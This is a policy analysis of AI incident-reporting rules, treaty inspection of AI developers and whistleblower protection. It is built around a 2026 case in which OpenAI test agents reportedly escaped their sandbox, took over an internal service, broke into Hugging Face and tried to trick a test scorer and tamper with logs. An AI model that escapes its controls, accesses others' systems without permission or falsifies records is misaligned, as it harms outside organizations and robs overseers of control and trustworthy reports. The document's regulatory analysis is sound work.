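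For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour on behalf of the nonprofit METR. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. The break-in injured nobody, but the agents reached five customer datasets.

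The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads to the cybersecurity test, which continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service | The maker of the software, which OpenAI tells about the flaw |
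| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the attack itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | The public |

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other services and that it was still notifying service owners. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when.

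California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua (2026), *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

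### The event under California's law

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

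- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

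Only the last could cover the break-in. Arnold and Llerena considered each part of it and doubted that the break-in met them all (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every means they had. Deception became easier to argue in August, when METR found that the agents had tried to trick the test's scorer and tamper with logs (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

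It is also debatable how far the exception for tests applies. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, but only inside a closed environment. KQED reads the exception as covering the whole event, whereas Arnold and Llerena say it arguably doesn't.

Higher catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show because the damage was small. But the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and several hundred agents had just carried out such an attack.

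Mission Local reports that a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its evidence of deception sixteen days later. If the office had decided otherwise, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, counting from 20 July. The report would have needed to include only the date, the reason the event qualified, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

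The first item on California's list wouldn't require a report if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody was injured.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

The New York and Illinois laws can be applied to the break-in only hypothetically. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must do so within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident has occurred, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, according to a PolicyRisk summary. OpenAI's deadline would have been 23 July. But Arnold and Llerena point out that New York copied California's definition, so the shorter deadline would probably not have produced a report.

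Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The law defines an incident the same way, so a developer there would face the same doubt before any deadline mattered.

The EU's AI Act was already in force for general-purpose models in July, although the Commission couldn't fine their developers until 2 August. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, turns this into deadlines that run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

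- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The break-in fits the second category, which would have made a first report due on 25 July. OpenAI could have objected that the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and that a voluntary code can't add to a statute. It could also have objected that the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, which the research model never entered. This second objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model whose agents reproduced part of the attack and copied private data into a public dataset. So the EU rules probably required a report, but only because Sol was involved. OpenAI's duty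 to report would have been weaker if the research model, the more dangerous of the two, had acted alone.

### Incidents that do little harm

Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which their AI systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those cases either.

An incident can also be much smaller. Suppose an agent being tested sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, and the developer did not notice for two months.

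None of the laws above would require a report if the tip injured nobody, did no serious damage and didn't involve deceiving the developer to escape its controls.

A shorter deadline wouldn't help much, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't start until someone checks for incidents. An implementing law would need to separately require companies to keep records of what their agents do outside the company and to check those records regularly, perhaps every week.

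The people affected by an incident sometimes need to know before a regulator does. A detective could spend days on the false tip while a state agency filed a report about it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the people their models affect, so OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 20 July was voluntary under that law. A treaty could require developers to notify those people.

### The nuclear notification convention of 1986

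States already have a treaty on telling each other about nuclear accidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* opened for signature that September and took effect in October.

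The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may affect another country's safety. It covers private companies' plants as well as the government's. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release and the likely spread, and add to this as it learns more. Each state names a contact point available day and night. Other countries can use the information freely unless the notifying state gave it in confidence.

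An AI treaty could copy the convention's two stages, its contact points and its rule that likely harm is enough to require notice. It should set a deadline in hours, since "forthwith" lets a government claim it was still gathering facts. The convention also lets the state where the accident happened judge whether it matters abroad, and sets no penalty for failing to notify.

A failure to report an AI incident would be harder to detect than a failure to report a nuclear accident. Radiation eventually sets off monitors in other countries, which can use wind data to trace it to its source. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and worked out that an AI agent was responsible, but didn't know whose it was. A country whose companies came under such an attack might suspect a hostile government and respond as if that government were responsible.

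### What a treaty would have to fix

Arnold and Llerena argue that current definitions of a reportable incident require developers to know too much before they report. Developers often have to investigate before they can tell whether a model deceived them or whether an event shows a higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security failure.

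The World Health Organization's rules work in a similar way. A government must answer four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is unusual and whether it may spread abroad. If at least two answers are yes, the government has 24 hours to notify the organization. Officials can answer the questions before they know how many people will fall ill.

A treaty definition based on these ideas would cover testing and internal use as well as released models. It would require notice whenever a frontier model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems or gets past its developer's monitoring, or an outsider gains access to its weights, even if no harm follows. Smaller events would go into a log that the developer submits every three months, the default interval in SB 53 for summaries of the risks from internal use. The last column of the table is an inference from the cases and does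 not appear in any law.

| Event | SB 53 definition | EU Code | Possible treaty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable within 5 days | Notice within 72 hours |
| Theft of weights, no injuries | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days | Notice within 72 hours |
| Agents take over an internal service | Reportable only if deceptive and a sign of higher catastrophic risk | Unclear | Notice within 72 hours if they get past monitoring |
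| False police tip (hypothetical) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Tell the police at once, then log it |

Developers may accept a wider definition. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's "reasonably believe" is a better trigger for the duty to report than California's "discovering", because under California's wording a company can always say that it hadn't finished investigating. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders had found that its agents controlled an internal service. A rule that used New York's wording and covered such near misses would have required a notice by 8 July, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. The notice might still not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own incident leaders didn't see how significant the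 message board was, and a government office reading two paragraphs might have missed it too.

The developer should report an incident in two stages. The first notice should take an hour to write, so that staff can get back to containing the problem. It should leave out technical details of any flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed, since a leak would help attackers. The full report must cover what the notice can't, including how long the developer took to notice the incident, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and what must change before testing resumes. OpenAI took 37 days from 20 July to publish its technical report. The EU Code allows up to 60 days after the incident is resolved, with updates at least every four weeks in the meantime, which seems reasonable.

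The authority also needs power to investigate, because a developer can limit a voluntary inquiry. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the warnings.

**Notice to other states.** Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. No treaty required the United States to tell Germany. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have agreed to protect it, but the Act doesn't require them to.

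The treaty should require the national authority to forward a first notice within 24 hours to the treaty body and to any country where the model affected someone. In a federal country such as the United States, the national government would need a right to receive reports that companies file with a state, because a state such as California can't carry out the treaty for the whole country.

**Reports can be used against the companies that make them.** On 24 August, a month after OpenAI came forward, Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Pennsylvania had already joined other states in demanding answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). These investigations may be justified, but another developer's lawyers could conclude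 that saying less is safer. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny.

Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, notifying authorities of an incident doesn't by itself increase a company's liability. US aviation rules give more protection to those who report. NASA has collected pilots' reports of their own mistakes since the 1970s, and the aviation regulator can't use them for enforcement except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

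The aviation rule is too generous for an AI company that has broken into someone else's computers, because it would let the company escape penalties for its own negligence by reporting it. A treaty could instead bar authorities from using the first notice as an admission of fault, and require them to reduce penalties for prompt reports. Prosecutors and victims could still use the company's logs and emails. A developer that files a false notice, or waits until a journalist or an employee reveals the incident, would lose the protection.

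### Too many reports or too few

The spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the narrow law by saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is fair, because agents run into restrictions constantly and an authority notified of every blocked attempt would stop reading the notices. Companies might also test less if they had to report every alarming result, which is a reason to require a minimum amount of testing as well.

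The workload looks manageable if the law lets developers record blocked attempts only in the quarterly log. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year like those in California's complaint, and a specialist spent two days on each, the work would take 800 working days a year, or about four full-time staff. Most incidents would need less than two days. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

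Late reports do more harm than unnecessary ones. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face was looking for an attacker whose developer, OpenAI, didn't yet know it was responsible, and the agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July. An authority holding notices from both companies could have connected them sooner. An unnecessary first notice takes an engineer an hour and an official perhaps a morning, so a treaty should accept many of them and let the treaty body narrow the definition after a year or two of reports.

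## The American chemical weapons statute: inspection access and trade secrets

An authority that doubts a developer's report needs a way to check it on the developer's premises. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives OPCW inspectors this kind of access to private chemical plants. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* reports more than 500 inspections in 29 countries by mid-June 1999, 120 of them at commercial plants. The American implementing law has detailed protections for companies' secrets, but it also takes back some of the access the United States promised in the treaty.

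### From declaration to report

A plant that handles more than a set quantity of a listed chemical declares it to its national authority, which passes the declaration to the OPCW. The OPCW chooses which plants to visit for routine inspections. It gives the government at least 48 hours' notice for chemicals on Schedule 2 and 120 hours for those on Schedule 3, which have wider commercial uses. Government officials escort the inspectors, who tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and may ask for samples. The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with their hosts within 24 hours of finishing, and write a confidential report within ten days.

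A challenge inspection can take place anywhere in a party's territory, including at undeclared sites. Tucker explains in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the inspection goes ahead once a party requests it, unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

The government under suspicion can protect unrelated secrets through what the Convention calls managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical tests to checking for listed substances, or let inspectors enter only a few rooms, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons. For example, a drug company could cover the gauges that show its process temperatures and let inspectors test the residue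 in the pipes.

Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, OPCW staff see only the information their work requires and sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If a staff member commits a serious breach, the OPCW's head can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. However, the annex also says that the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret must seek compensation elsewhere.

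### Consent, warrants and leaks

FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the loss of trade secrets first among American companies' concerns. Under the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), the government must ask a plant's owner for consent before any inspection, and the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue one if officials show, among other things, that the plant has a duty to report and that the OPCW selected it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which officials must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

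The statute provides for warrants because the American Constitution limits searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed consent or a warrant to enter a business. The Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it grants access. But a foreign government's suspicion may rest on intelligence that it won't show an American judge, and the judge could then refuse the warrant.

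Once officials have a warrant, a company that wilfully keeps inspectors out faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day (the 1998 figure). Anyone who does so knowingly also risks a year in prison. At $25,000 a day, keeping inspectors out for a year would cost an AI developer about $9 million, so an AI statute would need much larger fines.

An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. Excluding those agencies only partly reassures companies that a treaty inspection won't turn into a search for other offences, because the Act also requires the government to share what it learns with other agencies when they need it to enforce any law. Inspectors also can't look at pricing, personnel or research data unless the Convention requires it.

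An official who knowingly leaks a company's confidential information can go to prison for up to five years. The U.S. Congress extended this rule to OPCW staff, although a prosecution would depend on the OPCW waiving their immunity. Congress also let companies sue the United States for leaks by OPCW inspectors. The company must first produce basic evidence that the inspection caused the leak, and the government must then disprove it. If the company wins, the United States must impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years, and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak.

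### Three departures from the treaty

Critics have few complaints about those safeguards. They object to three other provisions:

- The president may refuse an inspection of any facility if it "may pose a threat" to national security.
- No sample may leave the United States for analysis.
- Companies need not report, or accept routine inspections for, mixtures with less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

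The president's power conflicts most directly with the Convention, which lets the Executive Council stop a challenge inspection but gives the inspected state no veto. Clinton administration officials called the provision boilerplate that would protect the country from frivolous requests. Smithson replies that the treaty already deters and punishes such requests. Under managed access, the government could also cover a secret aircraft engine and still let the inspectors in, which further weakens the administration's case.

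The ban on exporting samples would rarely matter, because inspectors carry their own instruments. But *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that an outside laboratory could settle a disputed case. Other governments would have little reason to trust an American laboratory's analysis of an American sample.

The concentration limits are less clearly a breach, because the Convention left the parties to agree on what counted as a low concentration. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had informally accepted 30 per cent for Schedule 3 chemicals before Congress chose 80. Triethanolamine, for instance, is used in cosmetics but can also be used to make a type of mustard gas. A plant producing a large amount of it in a 70 per cent solution would have to declare it under the 30 per cent rule but not under the 80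 per cent rule.

Smithson writes that the chemical industry had not asked for any of these provisions. The Congressional Research Service (2002) traces the first two to the Judiciary Committee's changes to the bill. The ban on exporting samples began earlier, as one of the binding conditions on the president that the U.S. Senate (1997) attached to its consent to ratification.

The Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not formally keep a right to refuse challenge inspections when it joined. Congress instead gave the president that right in domestic law. An AI treaty that only banned reservations would not prevent a country from doing the same.

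### Who copied the American exemptions

India's law contains two similar provisions. Section 4 of *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000) lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it would harm national security or India's "economic interests". This power covers fewer sites than the American one but gives more grounds for refusal. The chapter on inspections, *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture* (National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention), also forbids sending samples to laboratories outside India.

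Other evidence suggests that India copied the United States, though the resemblance doesn't prove it. Two governments, which Smithson doesn't name, had told the head of the OPCW that they would duplicate the ban on exporting samples. In 2001, Tucker wrote that India and Russia had taken steps to duplicate the American exemptions.

Russia and South Korea also copied American conduct, repeating almost word for word the American reasons for limiting the tagging and sampling of chemical munitions. At industrial plants, American officials defined the site so narrowly that inspectors couldn't confirm that banned chemicals were absent, although Tucker reports that the companies were generally willing to compromise.

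It is harder to show that the exemptions helped anyone cheat. No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first four years, so no president had one to refuse. The United States publicly accused Iran of making chemical weapons but did not request an inspection there. Tucker suggests that it may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources or feared a retaliatory request. But if Iran had refused an inspection on security grounds, the United States would have been in a weak position to complain.

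The delay in passing the American law did more visible damage. Congress passed it eighteen months after the Convention took effect, and agencies then argued over who would run the system. The United States declared its industrial plants only in May 2000, three years after the deadline. In the meantime, European plants had to take most of the routine inspections, and in 1999 European governments refused to accept more until the United States complied.

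The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the critics kept lobbying to amend the "treaty-breaking" sections. In January 2026, the U.S. Code's *National security exception* still gave the president the power to refuse inspections. Tucker proposed that a president could promise not to use this power. Such a promise would not need a vote in Congress, but it would not bind later presidents.

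An AI treaty could make copying less attractive by listing the only grounds on which a state may limit an inspection. A state that used one would have, say, three days to offer another way to show compliance. If it offered nothing, it would lose its own right to request inspections until it did.

### What an AI inspector would need

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight AI treaty proposals and found that seven provide for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections. Those inspectors could check most of the evidence they would need without anyone handling a model's weights. The table applies managed access to AI by inference, because no AI treaty has such rules.

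| What the inspector needs | What the company fears revealing | A way to reveal less |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Its capacity and plans for expansion | Check serial numbers on randomly chosen racks, and give the treaty body only the total |
| Power and network records | Its training schedule and its customers' activities | Provide daily totals for each cluster, with codes in place of customers' names |
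| Training logs | Algorithms and training data | Let inspectors read the logs on site and leave with only the total computation |
| Evaluation results | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Report a score for each test, without the questions and answers |
| Supervised access to a model | Weights, or enough answers to train a copy | Let inspectors ask a limited number of questions at a terminal that company staff control |

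Ansari notes that cloud providers' existing records don't cover companies' own data centres, so inspectors would have more to do at a site a developer owns than at one it rents.

Limiting what inspectors see to protect trade secrets also limits what they can find. Smithson points out that the OPCW's instruments could identify only chemicals in an incomplete database, so a negative result didn't rule out a banned substance. Test scores are limited in the same way, since a model that passes every test on biological weapons might still be able to break into power grids if nobody had tested for that. The authority should therefore be able to demand fuller access when a score looks wrong or an incident contradicts it.

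Training logs are the hardest item to check without exposing secrets. Four of the eight proposals include some form of proof of training. In one version, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at 10,000 points during the run and gives the inspector a hash of each copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the weights. The inspector later picks some intervals between those points at random. A computer at the developer's site repeats the training for those intervals and reports only whether the results match.

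If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, a check of 60 would catch at least one with a probability of about 95 per cent:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, each interval would take 10^22 FLOP and the whole check 6 × 10^23. A thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would finish in about 17 days. But repeating the same training rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so the inspector has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit. Inspectors also can't use this method to find undeclared runs. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature verification methods, so for the next few years inspectors would probably have to read logs on site.

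### The clauses a national law would need

The American Act supplies a model for several of these clauses, but not for all of them.

- **Entry without consent.** A judge on call should decide on a warrant within 12 hours. For a declared site, officials should need to show only that the treaty covers it and that the treaty body selected it properly. For an undeclared site, the judge should be able to examine secret intelligence in private. This would leave some time to spare under the MIRI draft's 24-hour limit for challenge inspections.
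- **Data classification.** The law should separate what the treaty body may receive, such as total computation, from what only the national authority may hold, such as serial numbers. Weights and source code should never leave the company's premises.
- **Onward sharing.** The authority should not pass company data to ministries that promote the domestic AI industry, or to other governments except as the treaty requires. It should be able to give police evidence of serious crimes.
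- **Security of the authority.** Outside experts should try to break into its systems every year. If they succeed, its staff should view company data only on the company's premises until the authority fixes the problem.
- **Liability for leaks.** Prison terms should apply to officials, contractors, former staff and international inspectors. The treaty would have to oblige the treaty body to waive its inspectors' immunity in serious cases.
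- **Compensation.** The state should pay the company first and then pursue whoever leaked the information. The American Act makes companies give a year's notice before they sue, which is too long for AI, since a stolen training method may be obsolete by then.

The EU's AI Act covers part of this list. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can examine a general-purpose model if it finds the developer's documents insufficient or suspects a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API, an interface for sending the model questions from outside software, or by other technical means, including access to source code. Neither article mentions entering a data centre, so these powers are better suited to examining a known model than to finding undeclared chips.

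The AI Act is stronger on confidentiality than the American statute in one respect. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The 1998 Act punishes people who leak data but sets no security standard for the agencies that store it. However, the AI Act sets no prison term for leaks and has no compensation scheme of its own, so companies have to rely on general EU and national law.

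### Could an inspector take the weights to a rival state?

Inspections might help a rival government steal a model it couldn't build. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Stolen weights can run the same day on suitable chips, whereas a stolen chemical process is useful only to someone who can build a plant. Imprisoning the thief or compensating the company would not get the weights back.

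But nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, so the site mainly has to control devices and connections. Inspectors could leave their phones outside and work in a room without internet access, while company staff operate the computers. Algorithms are harder to protect. Smithson observes that no rule can control what chemical inspectors remember, and an experienced engineer could likewise remember a new training method after reading a few pages of code.

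The inspectors' own equipment could also hide a transmitter. In one early chemical inspection, American escorts refused to lend the inspectors a power adapter, or let them buy one, because it wasn't on the list of approved equipment. A data centre operator would have better reason than a chemical site to be this strict. One solution is for inspectors to bring several identical devices and let the host choose which one to use and which ones to take apart.

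The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government reject individual inspectors, and the 1998 Act directs the president to consider whether an inspector would endanger the country's security or "economic well-being". Inspectors under an AI treaty could come from countries without frontier developers, although a rival's intelligence service might recruit them.

With these precautions, inspectors could count chips and read power meters without access to the weights. Supervised tests of a model carry more risk, because a security mistake could expose the weights. The MIRI draft's plan for American and Chinese inspectors to check training code carries the most risk, because they would have to read the code. The United States and China would be more likely to accept chip counts first and leave code checks to their own national authorities.

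## The EU Whistleblower Directive and California's SB 53: protecting employees who report

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, and company staff decide much of what inspectors see there. Chip counts and power meters won't show that a manager deleted an alarming test result, or that a developer logged one training run as two smaller projects. The engineers who did the work would know, so a frontier AI treaty would need a way for them to tell an authority without losing their jobs or savings.

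In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal.

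### How the Directive works

The EU adopted its general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, in October 2019. Like a treaty, it binds states, and each had to pass its own statute. It covers breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, nuclear safety and data protection.

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' staff, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. A technician in Lyon whose firm maintains a developer's cooling equipment would therefore be covered if she reported a suspicion that the developer was hiding a training run, even though the developer doesn't employ her.

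The employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She may report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording, so dividing a training run to stay below a threshold might count. Her motives are irrelevant, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), so she would keep her protection even if she disliked the developer.

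Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a worker can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, though they don't have to open it to contractors. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and tell the worker within three months what is being done about it. An authority can take six months in justified cases. These response deadlines are too slow for AI, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP can finish in about a month.

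An employee can go public if nobody takes appropriate action on her report in time. She can do so at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is colluding with the developer.

Under the EU Directive, an employee who is dismissed after reporting only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for the dismissal. The employee can't waive these rights by contract, so neither a non-disclosure agreement nor a private arbitration clause would stop her from relying on them. Member states may give whistleblowers more protection, but they can't use the Directive to justify lowering the protection they already give.

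### Late laws and uneven ones

The deadline for national laws was 17 December 2021. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden met it. The Commission opened proceedings against the other 24 states the next month, and in March 2023 it took six of them to the EU Court of Justice.

In March 2025 the Court ordered five of the six to pay, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) reports:

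| State | Lump sum |
|---|---|
| Germany | €34 million |
| Czech Republic | €2.3 million |
| Hungary | €1.75 million |
| Estonia | €500,000, plus €1,500 a day until it complied |
| Luxembourg | €375,000 |

Twenty-four of the 27 member states had reported complete laws by the end of 2023, before the Court decided the first of the six cases, so the threat of a fine may have influenced governments more than the fines themselves.

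*Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that all 27 EU member states now have whistleblower laws, whereas only eight had comprehensive ones before the Directive. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no court that can fine governments for delay, and after 28 years 67 per cent of its member states had the laws it requires. The comparison somewhat favours the EU, because its members are richer and already share a legal system.

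The European Commission found shortcomings in the national laws implementing the Directive. Several required people to report internally first, which the Directive doesn't allow. Several left out groups such as contractors or trainees, and a few appeared to take the whistleblower's motives into account. Several also weakened the rule on the burden of proof, for example by requiring the whistleblower to produce initial evidence of retaliation.

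The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) judged in April that no national law fully complied with the directive, and reported that the Commission had not yet taken enforcement action over the laws' content. Germany paid €34 million for passing its law late, but no state has yet paid a penalty for passing an inadequate one. An AI treaty body would need to check the content of national laws as well as whether states have passed them.

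The EU could also weaken the Directive's minimum requirements. The Commission is evaluating the Directive, and Nowers and Terracol expect business groups to ask for internal reporting channels to be mandatory only for employers with 250 or more staff. Under that change, a frontier developer with 200 staff would not need one.

### When the Directive reached AI

A single sentence in the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the Directive to breaches of the Act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office had opened an anonymous inbox, but people who reported breaches of the Act had no automatic protection against retaliation and had to rely on the Office to keep their names secret (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Office aims to say within 14 working days whether a report falls within its powers.

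An employee can now report, for example, that a developer protects its most capable model poorly against theft. Employees can't yet report breaches of the duties covering most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, because an amending law postponed those duties to December 2027, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

In a guide for AI workers, Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection extends to risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. They also warn that some states may be slow to add the AI Act to their national laws. The Commission had found that several states failed to add other new EU acts, so an employee's protection could depend on whether their national parliament had added the AI Act.

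### California and the other American texts

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect fewer people than the Directive but cover some dangers that don't involve breaking the law. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a developer's safety team qualifies. An engineer who maintains its chips probably doesn't, and a contractor's technician doesn't either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

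Covered employees may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report such a danger even if the developer has broken no rule. Reports can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 doesn't mention the press or foreign authorities. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

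Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must show the reports to its directors and officers, except those a report accuses. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees.

SB 53 makes it harder than the Directive does for an employer to justify a dismissal. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person even without the report. Nowers and Terracol argue that the Directive's "duly justified grounds" standard gives an employer more room to find another reason.

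Outsiders can find it hard to establish why an employee was dismissed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Even if her objections were the reason, SB 53 might not have protected her, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties or very large damage.

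CSIS reports that legislators removed whistleblower protections from New York's RAISE Act. The protections in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered contractors.

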